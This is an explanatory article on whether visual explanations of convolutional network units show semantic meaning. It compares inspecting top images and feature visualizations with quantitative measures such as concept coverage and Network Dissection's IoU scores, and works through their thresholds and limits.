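# Do visual explanations of convolutional units show semantic meaning? Visual inspection and quantitative validation compared

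## What a highlighted region shows and what it is taken to mean

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it, and in a classifier the last layer gives one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". Training, rather than a programmer, determines the steps in between by adjusting the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. A network can therefore classify well even when the people who trained it have little idea what its intermediate numbers stand for.

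One popular way to find out what a component of a network responds to is to collect the photographs that give it the highest output, mark the part of each photograph where that output is high, and look for what the marked parts share. If most of them contain lamps, researchers call the component a "lamp detector". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* on a copy of AlexNet, an influential network design from 2012, which they had trained to distinguish 205 kinds of scene. In its last convolutional layer they found six components that responded to lamps, nine to people and fifteen to buildings, although the training labels named only scenes. How much evidence we need for such a name depends on what we take it to mean.

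### From filter to highlighted region

The named component is a unit, meaning one channel of a convolutional layer. It is a single learned filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position of the image. Desai and Li (2025), in slides for a University of Washington course, use the example of a 32 × 32 pixel image with three colour values per pixel and a 5 × 5 × 3 filter. At each position, the filter covers 75 image values. The network multiplies each value by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get one number. Repeating this wherever the filter fits produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, which is the unit's activation map for that image. Many networks then set the negative values to zero. Researchers say that a unit fires at a position when its value there is high.

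Deeper layers work the same way, except that their filters run over the previous layer's activation maps instead of over pixels. The maps also shrink with depth. In the AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues, the first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 × 55 values, and the fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units with maps of 13 × 13. Some papers call a unit a channel, a filter, a feature or a neuron, while *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely read online article on the network GoogLeNet, uses "neuron" only for a channel's value at one position.

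Each value in an activation map depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The architecture sets the maximum size of this region, which is 195 × 195 pixels for the pooled output of AlexNet's fifth layer. Zhou and colleagues expected the part that affects the activation to be smaller, and measured it. They took each unit's top images, the ones that activated it most strongly out of about 200,000, and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11 × 11 pixel patch covering a different spot in every copy. A spot mattered if covering it changed the activation a lot. After centring and averaging these measurements, they estimated that the region that mattered was about 72 pixels on a side for units in the scene network, and about 70 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of single objects. These regions are much smaller than the maximum, but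 each activation value still summarises a sizeable part of the photograph.

To lay the map over a photograph, one has to enlarge it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring values with a smooth transition. They then keep only the positions where the enlarged map reaches a threshold, and these positions form the highlighted region. The threshold $T$ is the value that the unit's activation $a$ exceeds at 0.5% of all positions, counted over every image in the probe dataset (the images on which they record the unit's responses):

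$$P(a > T) = 0.005$$

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies nearly the same procedure to a deeper network, VGG-16, but uses the top 1% instead of the top 0.5%.

Some of what one sees in a highlighted region therefore comes from the procedure. If a photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 13 × 13 map corresponds to a square about 17 pixels across, so a contour that seems to follow the edge of a lampshade is smooth because of the interpolation. The threshold also affects what is highlighted. It is set from each unit's own values so that every unit exceeds it at about 0.5% of positions, which for a 13 × 13 map is a little under one cell per image on average. Even a unit with random weights would have highlighted regions. A region marks where a unit's output is high compared with its output elsewhere, and its presence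 alone is no evidence that the unit has a meaning.

### Three kinds of picture

Top images with highlighted regions are only one kind of visual explanation that researchers use. They are real photographs, and they show how one unit responded to the images that activated it most strongly. Researchers usually show only a small number of them. Zhou and colleagues showed human raters 60 images per unit, and the raters for *Network Dissection* saw 15.

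A feature visualization is a synthetic image. It starts as random noise, and an optimization procedure then changes it step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal and the step as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation of the unit on image $x$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The derivative gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the activation. This is still in essence the method that Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. It finds a local maximum, with no guarantee that a stronger image does not exist somewhere else. Left to itself it also tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit and resembles nothing, so practitioners add constraints: they penalise fine-grained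 patterns, jitter the image between steps, or restrict the search to images that a second network can generate. What comes out is a picture of the unit's response under those constraints. *Feature Visualization* concedes that with the strongest of them it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the constraint.

Synthetic images have a clear advantage over photographs because, at least under weak constraints, the optimization starts from noise and adds content only to raise the unit's activation. Photographs of lamps often contain bedside tables, so the top images for a unit that responds to lamps will often contain them too, whether or not they affect the unit.

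A class heatmap is again an overlay on a real photograph, and for this reason people easily confuse it with the highlighted region of a unit. It belongs to a prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute it for one image and one class $c$ as follows. They take the activation maps $A^k$ of all units $k$ in the last convolutional layer, and for each unit they average over its positions the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to the map:

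$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions, and $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how much the score for the class would rise if the activation of unit $k$ rose. The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative values set to zero. For VGG-16, it is a 14 × 14 grid that combines 512 units. If the heatmap for "bedroom" is bright over a lamp, the layer as a whole contributed evidence for "bedroom" from that area. This does not show that any single unit responds to lamps, and quite different mixtures of units could give the same heatmap. Bau, Zhu and colleagues distinguish between asking "where" the evidence for a decision is, which a heatmap shows, and asking "what" it is, which is the aim of studying units.

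### What the caption claims

*Network Dissection* opens with a figure whose caption says that unit 13 of a network for classifying places "detects table lamps". Captions like this are common and convenient, but they combine several claims. The first is that the unit fires in the marked part of these images. The second is that "lamp" describes what makes the unit fire and, by implication, when it stays silent. Most readers will also infer that the network uses the unit to represent lamps, so that lamps influence the final decision through this unit.

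We observe that the unit fires in this region, and anyone with the network, the images and the threshold can recompute the map and get the same result. We are hypothesising when we say that "lamp" describes the unit's behaviour, or that the network uses the unit to represent lamps, and finding more highlighted regions of the same kind would not turn either hypothesis into an observation.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, hold that a good explanation tells us which inputs activate a unit strongly and which do not. A panel of top images contains only inputs that activate the unit strongly, so it cannot show which inputs do not. Even the inputs it does contain often fit more than one description. A region about 70 pixels across that contains a lamp also contains a bright patch against a darker wall, a cone-like outline and perhaps the corner of a table. *Understanding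 Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, lists this ambiguity among the drawbacks of working from preferred images, along with the difficulty of summarizing a large set of them in one description.

*Feature Visualization* describes a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. A single synthetic image for the unit shows two eyes and some downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the optimization has to produce several different images, some have no eyes and one has upward curves. "Dog head" would therefore have been a reasonable but wrong caption for the first image, and fur texture is a better description. Photographs from the dataset broadly support this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture are close to dog fur.

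A description of what activates a unit does not show whether the network uses the unit's output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role in how the network handles trees. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that certain GoogLeNet units detect curves, and they use different evidence for activation and use. Photographs, synthetic images and drawn test curves support their account of what activates the units. To study how the network uses them, they examine the weights leading into later layers, where units for circles and spirals take the curve units as input. Ablation also tests for use, by setting a unit's activation to zero to see what the network can no longer do. If a unit always responded to lamps but later layers gave its output almost no weight, its top images would look the same as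 if those layers relied on it.

### Agreement and coverage

Two simple proportions make the claim about description testable. Top-image agreement is the share of a unit's strongest activations that show the concept, where a concept is any property that people can name and label in images. Concept coverage is the share of the concept's instances that activate the unit. In symbols, if $A$ is the set of images that activate the unit strongly and $C$ the set of images that show the concept,

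$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

In practice $A$ is often much smaller for agreement than for coverage, because people judge only a few dozen top images.

A unit can have high top-image agreement but low concept coverage. Suppose that 50 of a unit's 60 top images show lamps, so its top-image agreement is 50/60, or 0.83. (Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, use these figures to explain the measure; the rest of the example is invented.) Suppose also that the probe dataset contains 5,000 images with lamps, and that the unit fires on 400 of them. Its concept coverage is then 400/5,000, or 0.08. Anyone who looked through the 60 images would see lamps in most of them and feel sure of the label "lamp", yet the unit fails to fire on 4,600 of the 5,000 lamp images. Its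 agreement would still exceed the 0.75 threshold that Zhou and colleagues used when they sorted units by type of concept.

Coverage may be low because the unit responds to only one sort of lamp, in which case a narrower name would make the caption accurate. Each of the six lamp units in the scene network did seem to favour a particular type. The unit may instead respond to something that a minority of lamps share with other things, such as a glowing patch of a certain size. A stricter threshold also lowers coverage without any change in the unit. The 0.83 applies only to the top 60 images. If the unit fires on 1,600 images altogether, only a quarter of those show a lamp.

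The papers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite senses. Zhou and colleagues and Gale and colleagues call top-image agreement precision, and Gale and colleagues call concept coverage recall, or hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues call agreement recall and coverage precision. Both usages are correct, because they differ in what is treated as the predictor. The older usage treats the unit as a predictor of the concept, so a lamp image on which the unit does not activate is a miss. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a predictor of the unit's activation, so the same image is a false alarm. Intersection over union, a measure of overlap that penalises both kinds of error, has the same value under either usage.

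Oikarinen and colleagues also use a small example to show why one of the two proportions is not enough. Agreement alone does not rule out names that are too broad, and coverage alone does not rule out names that are too narrow. Their dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit fires on the first three, so its correct name is "pet". The name "animal" has a perfect agreement of 1, since everything that activates the unit is an animal, but its coverage is only 0.5. The name "dog" has a coverage of 1 but an agreement of 0.67.

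### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single name fits it. The standard example, which Olah and colleagues discuss, is a GoogLeNet unit that fires on cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthetic images for this unit show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, which is evidence against the unit detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit that fires on dog heads from every angle is not polysemantic, because one concept covers all its top images, even though they may look just as varied.

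Top images can hide the fact that a unit is polysemantic because they come only from the upper end of its activation range. Suppose, in another invented example, that a unit reaches values up to 30 on cat faces and up to 20 on car fronts. If the probe dataset has at least 60 cat faces that score above 20, the top 60 images will all be cats, and the cars will appear only further down the list. Top images can also miss a concept that is rare in the probe dataset or absent from it. Olah and colleagues examined their curve units far more thoroughly than is usual, but they acknowledge that their arguments do not fully exclude another kind of stimulus that is rare or activates the units more weakly.

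A single feature visualization can have the same problem, because the optimization may settle on one concept and leave out the others. For the cat and car unit, *Feature Visualization* revealed the mixture by forcing the synthetic images to differ from one another. With photographs, the solution is to sample from the whole range of activations. It also helps to re-examine the top images that do not fit the name. The invented lamp example had ten of these, which the agreement score simply counts as errors. If eight of the ten showed, say, mushrooms, they would be the only visible sign of a second concept.

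## Evidence from looking at the images

Researchers named the first well-known units by looking at pictures, and the careful researchers put much work into the pictures before naming any units.

### Projecting activations back to pixels

A photograph that strongly activates a unit also contains much that is irrelevant to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to remove the irrelevant parts by tracing a single activation back to the pixels that caused it. Their network was an eight-layer variant of AlexNet, trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet.

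Zeiler and Fergus set every activation in a layer to zero except the one they want to examine, then undo the layers one at a time until they reach the pixels. Max pooling is awkward to undo because it shrinks an activation map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and discards that value's position. They therefore record the position in a "switch" while the photograph passes forward through the network, and use the switch on the way back to put the value where it came from. They then set negative values to zero and apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

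They did this for the nine strongest activations of each unit in a random selection from layers two to five, and printed the matching photograph patches alongside. Selecting units at random was a good choice, because readers otherwise have to guess how many dull units were left out. In the second layer, the projections showed corners and combinations of edge and colour. The third layer had textures such as mesh, the fourth had dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had whole objects such as keyboards in varied poses. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed the grass behind the foreground objects, which anyone naming the unit from the photographs alone would probably have missed.

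To check that the projections showed the real cause of an activation, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each of three photographs and recorded the activity of the strongest unit in the fifth layer. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. They took this to validate their other projections too, but three examples are limited evidence for that. The experiment also showed that the strongest unit in a layer is not always one that the classification depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest unit responded to faces, but the prediction depended on a dog.

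The switches are a weak point of the method because they come from the particular photograph, so a projection inherits some of the photograph's layout regardless of what the unit has learned. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that in a network without max pooling, which has no switches to record, the method no longer produced sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. Some of the sharpness in the original projections probably came from the switches.

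Even so, the pictures proved useful. In AlexNet's first layer, Zeiler and Fergus saw filters for very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. In the second layer they saw artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer moving its filters across the image in four-pixel steps. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the steps to two pixels. The artefacts disappeared, and the share of ImageNet validation images whose correct class was not among the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. A finer first layer might have helped for some other reason, so the improvement does not prove that their diagnosis was right. But they got the idea for the change from the pictures, and the error rate used to test it does not depend on visual judgement.

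### Asking outsiders to name the units

Zeiler and Fergus interpreted their own pictures, as was normal practice. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls the resulting subjectivity a major limitation of visualization. Zhou and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name what the images showed, because they expected naive annotators to be less biased.

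They already had a reason to look for objects in their scene network. In an earlier experiment, they took correctly classified scenes and removed labelled objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class score least, until the network misclassified the scene. At that point, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and a bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores.

Before showing anything to the workers, the researchers cut each top image down to the region that had excited the unit. They found this region using the unit's activation map and its receptive field, which they had estimated with the occlusion procedure already described. The estimated receptive fields were only about 18 pixels across in the first layer, a quarter of their size in the last convolutional layer.

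A worker then saw 60 of these segments for one unit and had three things to do:

1. Name the theme that the segments share, in the worker's own words. "Car", "blue" and "vertical lines" were all acceptable.
2. Mark the segments that do not fit the name.
3. Assign the name to one of six types, which run from simple elements and colours, through materials, surfaces and object parts, to objects and whole scenes.

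Zhou and colleagues also planted three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers who failed to reject them could not submit the task. A unit's top-image agreement is the share of segments that fit its name. Unit 13 in the last convolutional layer was named "lamps" with an agreement of 0.84, or about 50 of the 60 segments. Other units reached 0.96 for "legs" and 0.93 for "ocean". Zhou and colleagues required an agreement of 0.75 to count a unit towards any type, which excluded "pool table" (0.70), "dinner table" (0.60) and "shrubs" (0.54). About 60% of the units in each layer passed. Among these, colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones.

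The lamp unit's score of 0.84 is a fair summary of what people saw, but the same worker invents the name and judges which segments fit it. The score therefore measures how well a name fits the images that suggested it, and a vague name will tend to score higher than a precise one. The planted images show that the worker was paying attention, but they are too easy to reject to show that "lamps" is a better name than "bright things indoors". The paper gives no reason for setting the threshold at 0.75, and a threshold of 0.85 would have excluded the lamp unit. Zhou and colleagues report that 115 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer have no object name. They suggest that these units may represent textures or parts, or that the network had not finished learning.

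### Synthetic images

The workers could only name what the photographs contained. *Feature Visualization* avoids this restriction by synthesising the images, and most of the article is about getting the synthesis to work. The first step is to choose what to maximise. For a unit in the sense used here, this is the whole activation map, so the unit can fire anywhere in the image. Other options are the value at a single position, the activity of an entire layer or the score of a class.

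The second choice is which of the constraints described earlier to use against noise. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, suppresses real edges along with the noise. For their own images, the authors use jitter and similar changes. Before each of 2,560 steps, they shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again. These changes discourage patterns that excite the unit only at one exact alignment, while shapes such as an eye or a curve remain.

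The authors also adjust the image's spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its individual pixels. They find that the results "seem a lot better", but admit that a fair comparison is hard and that they cannot tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. Judging the results by eye makes the method slightly circular, because if researchers adjust the constraints until the pictures look like something, they have partly caused the resemblance themselves. Others have since tested directly how reliable such pictures are.

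To get several different images for one unit, the authors optimize a batch together and add a term that rewards difference. For each image $a$ they compute a matrix $G_a$ from the activation maps $A^i$ of the units in a layer:

$$(G_a)_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A^i_{xy}A^j_{xy}, \qquad C = -\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

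An entry of $G_a$ is large when units $i$ and $j$ fire at the same positions, so the matrix describes the textures and shapes in the image but not their positions. The term $C$ is highest when the matrices of different images have little in common. Besides the fur and cat-and-car cases, the article includes a unit in a later layer for which this term produced several types of ball. But the term can also introduce unrelated content, such as stray eyes, and mix kinds of ball that a person would keep apart.

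Synthetic images also show only the extremes of a unit's range. Optimization can produce an image that excites the unit as much as possible or one that suppresses it. To see what produces intermediate responses, *Feature Visualization* recommends looking at photographs from the whole spectrum of activations.

### What inspection can find

Looking at images can reveal concepts that nobody has listed in advance, whereas a method like *Network Dissection*, which scores units against labelled images, can only return concepts that somebody has labelled. Olah and colleagues describe a group of GoogLeNet units that puzzled them at first and that fire where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They call these units high-low frequency detectors, and think the network uses them to find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background. A set of labels chosen beforehand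 would probably not have included this concept. Once they had the idea, they could test it like any other hypothesis, using drawn images.

Inspection is also quick. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduces a tool that displays the activations in every layer while a webcam is running, and reports that watching the display respond builds useful intuitions. A user who suspects that a unit responds to faces can test this in a few seconds by covering their face and seeing what changes.

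### The case against relying on it

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) accept that research starts with intuition but argue that too much interpretability research stops there. A vivid picture makes people feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. People looking through many images may also pick out the ones that fit their expectations, perhaps without noticing, which the paper compares to a Rorschach test.

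An example from Huszár shows how far a picture can be from a unit's ordinary behaviour. In this example, a unit responds to random noise, which looks like static on an old television. The most probable single image under such noise is a uniform grey, because every pixel is then at its average value. Yet practically no noise image looks like that, because among thousands of pixels, some are always far from the average. An optimizer searching for the best input may therefore produce a grey square, even though the images that actually excite the unit are all static.

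They also object to missing baselines. *Feature Visualization*, from Olah's group, provides a useful one by examining random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the units in a layer. These often looked interpretable too, although less often than single units did. The article states that its examples of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability. If random mixtures often give coherent sets of top images, such a set is weaker evidence that a unit represents the concept it is named after.

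The last objection is about scale. At 60 images per unit, one layer of 256 units requires 15,360 judgements, and a researcher who wants to know whether a finding holds for other networks or training runs has to repeat the work for each one. People are also poor at ranking what they see. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, shows top images for units named "head", "lamp" and "car" next to scores that range from 0.23 down to 0.02.

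Leavitt and Morcos overstate the case when they cite Zeiler and Fergus, and Zhou and colleagues, as examples of claims that rest solely on visualization or qualitative properties. Zeiler and Fergus also ran an occlusion test, though a limited one, and Zhou and colleagues reported agreement scores and compared some units with labelled objects.

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the kind of hypothesis they want by improving an example in four steps. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN means deep neural network and a feature-selective neuron is one that responds to a particular property, such as curves. They rate this version very weak because nobody can say what we would observe if these neurons were not the "foundation", so nothing could refute it.

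The weak version predicts that we should find selective neurons if selectivity matters to the network. A search could fail to find them, so the claim is falsifiable. But finding them would mean little without an estimate of how many would appear by chance, and they might exist for reasons unrelated to how well the network works. The lamp units are evidence of about this strength. Zhou and colleagues compared their network with one trained on ImageNet, which is a partial baseline, but they had no estimate of how many units would pass 0.75 by chance.

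In the average version, selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy. This causal claim can be tested by ablating selective neurons, which should lower accuracy. But a drop alone would not confirm the claim, because ablating almost any neuron might lower accuracy somewhat.

The strong version of the hypothesis predicts a specific pattern of accuracy loss. Ablating neurons that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, such as images of round objects, and the loss should grow with the neuron's selectivity. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on combinations of neurons than on single ones. If so, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing any one neuron. Leavitt and Morcos say the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency, which is hard to square with their earlier point that ablation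 in a trained network cannot test sufficiency. The strong version is still a much better hypothesis. For the lamp unit, it would predict something that no panel of top images could show, which is that ablating unit 13 lowers accuracy most on scenes with lamps, and more than ablating a unit that does not respond to lamps.

### Curve detectors as a test case

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) showed how much more one can learn by adding measurements to the pictures. They studied ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet and split the claim "this unit detects curves" into four: that curves themselves cause the activation, rather than something that tends to accompany them; that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that it has no second function; and that the ten units together cover every orientation.

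They began with photographs from across the whole activation range of one unit, number 379, which fires in only 11% of cases. Curves like the one in its feature visualization activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it less. Images with activations around zero showed mostly straight lines, and those with the most negative values showed curves facing the wrong way. Many of the images with the strongest activations showed clocks, which might suggest that the unit detects clocks. To rule this out, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights leading into the unit and visualized the result, which showed the curves in each image.

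Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are very rare, and when the authors weighted the images by how often each activation occurs, most of the curves seemed to fall where the unit fired weakly or not at all, which suggests low concept coverage. The authors attributed this result at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and therefore did not publish a precision-recall curve. When they weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected output. This measure is reasonable because large activations have more influence on later layers, but it shows how much of the unit's output comes from curves, not how many curves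 the unit detects.

The experiments with controlled images give stronger evidence. When the authors rotated photographs of curves, each unit's response rose and fell in a smooth bump around its own orientation, and as one unit stopped firing the next one started. They also drew curves from scratch, varying orientation and curvature independently, and some of these drawings drove the unit to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on the dataset. When they drew angles, the strongest responses grew as the corners were rounded off. If the unit responded to any shape with the right orientation, a sharp corner should have worked about as well as an arc. The drawings also showed, as the photographs had not, that barely perceptible changes in a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

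The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on these images. Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights arranged along a curve in the 5 × 5 block that connects an earlier, simpler curve unit to a later one with the same orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the algorithm that curve units use. The resulting curve units approximate the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely if the account were wrong.

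Several parts of this work still depend on someone's judgement. One author, Cammarata, did all the labelling and decided what counted as a curve and what as an imperfect one. When the unit fired on images that he had not labelled as curves, the authors visualized the weighted activations again, saw subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that in these cases the unit was better at detecting curves than a person. They may be right, since Cammarata had afterimages from looking at so many curves and could easily have missed some. But they relied on another visualization to count the unit's apparent errors as successes, and a second labeller would have been a better check. Naming a unit also takes judgement. One unit in the next layer looks like a curve detector with odd extra responses until one notices that its photographs show the tops of cups and pans, and the authors themselves use it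 to illustrate how subjective interpretation can be. *Curve Detectors* also does not include the experiment in the strong hypothesis above, which is to ablate curve units and measure accuracy on round objects.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten units but spent months. Automation may reduce this time. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses a computed sensitivity score to trace the connections between the units involved in a concept in ResNet50, a much deeper network. Cammarata and colleagues are not very worried about the time needed, because they had understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, and they think a feature visualization and some photographs are usually enough to see the main function of a family of units. Their first glance was right for curves. But curves are a favourable case, since anyone can draw thousands of them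 with exactly the radius and orientation they want, which is much harder to do with lamps. We also cannot tell from ten units in one layer how often a first glance is wrong.

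## Measuring overlap with labelled concepts

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues use photographs in which people have already outlined lamps and other concepts, so they don't need thousands of convincing drawings. For each unit, a computer compares the highlighted region with the outlines of more than a thousand concepts and names the unit after the concept that fits best. This means nobody has to judge 15,360 image segments to cover one layer. The comparison also includes photographs to which the unit does not respond, which a panel of top images leaves out.

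Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and applied it to AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added a fifth network, DenseNet-161, and several further checks.

### The Broden dataset

The outlines come from Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of annotated images. Its concepts fall into six categories:

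| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | a program |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |

Objects, parts and materials are outlined accurately to the pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

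Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words of position such as "left", and removed 29 words that they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues report a total of 1,197 concepts. The categories in the table add up to more, presumably because some words occur in more than one of them.

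### From activation map to name

For each unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and mark the unit's highlighted region, with the map enlarged to the size of the annotation and the threshold set at the top 0.5% of positions.
2. Compute the overlap between the highlighted regions and each concept over the whole dataset.
3. Take the concept with the highest overlap, and accept it as the unit's name if the score is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues then call the unit a detector for that concept.
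4. Count the different names in the layer. This is the number of unique detectors, so six lamp units add only one to it.

The network needs no further training for this. The measure of overlap in the second step is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the highlighted region of unit $k$ in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$, and the bars count pixels. The formula sums over all images before dividing, so it gives one score for the whole dataset rather than an average of per-image scores. For the concept "lamp", the denominator includes pixels that the unit highlights in photographs without lamps, as well as lamp pixels that it fails to highlight. IoU therefore falls with both false alarms and misses, and it passes the sanity tests that Oikarinen and colleagues later devised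 for such scores.

The sums exclude images that have no label from the same category as $c$. A photograph from the texture collection might show a dog that nobody outlined, and a dog unit's response to it should not count as an error.

Whole-image labels fit less well into this scheme. Suppose a unit highlights the beds in all bedrooms and nothing else, and the beds fill a fifth of each photograph. Its IoU with "bedroom" would be 0.2, although the unit picks out every bedroom without a mistake.

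When Bau and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth, much as the human raters had found in 2014. Two further results suggest that the counts reflect properties of the networks. Copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from its input.

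### What a score of 0.04 permits

An IoU of 0.04 sounds tiny, and it helps to work out what it implies. Let $h$ be the share of all pixels that the unit highlights, $c$ the share that the concept covers, $i$ the share where the two overlap, and $s$ the IoU. Then

$$s = \frac{i}{h + c - i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = \frac{s\,(h+c)}{1+s}.$$

If a unit highlights 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 1%, an IoU of 0.04 means that they overlap on about 0.058% of all pixels. This overlap is about 12% of the highlighted area and about 6% of the concept's area. The IoU is about twelve times the 0.003 expected from highlighting places at random, but about 88% of the highlighted area still lies outside the concept.

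The top images can still look perfect, because most of the 88% may lie among the weaker responses that the 0.5% threshold also admits.

The cutoff also demands different things for concepts of different sizes. With the highlighted area fixed at 0.5% of pixels, the formula gives these values for an IoU of exactly 0.04:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highlighted area on the concept | Part of the concept highlighted | IoU by chance |
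|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 12% | 6% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 81% | 4% | 0.005 |

For a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit passes only if at least four fifths of its highlighted area lies on the concept. Even a unit that highlighted nothing but the concept could not score above 0.05, because its highlighted area is too small. The eleven colours together cover all the pixels, so each covers about 9% on average. A colour that covers more than 12.5% can never be accepted as a unit's name, even if the unit highlights only that colour.

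This arithmetic probably explains much of the effect of changing the activation threshold. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of highlighted positions from 0.25% to 4%, and more units received colour and texture labels at larger shares. For example, the best label for both a painting unit and a horse unit was "brown" at a loose threshold. Zhou and colleagues prefer the tight threshold because it brings out what distinguishes the two units, which is reasonable. But both units do respond to brown things, so both kinds of label are true, and the choice of 0.5% determines which one a unit gets.

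The critique *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cutoff of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. It also notes that even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. On their project page, Bau and colleagues display 30 selected units from three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293, about half of them below 0.14. For a concept that covers 1% of pixels, a score of 0.14 would mean that 37% of the highlighted area falls on the concept, and a score of 0.293 would mean 68%. Since these units were chosen as showcase examples, a typical unit just above the cutoff must match its named concept much less well.

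The critique's claim that only a small fraction of ResNet's units meet even this low standard is less convincing. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, counts 858 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. That is about 42% of the layer's 2,048 units, not including those labelled as parts, textures or scenes.

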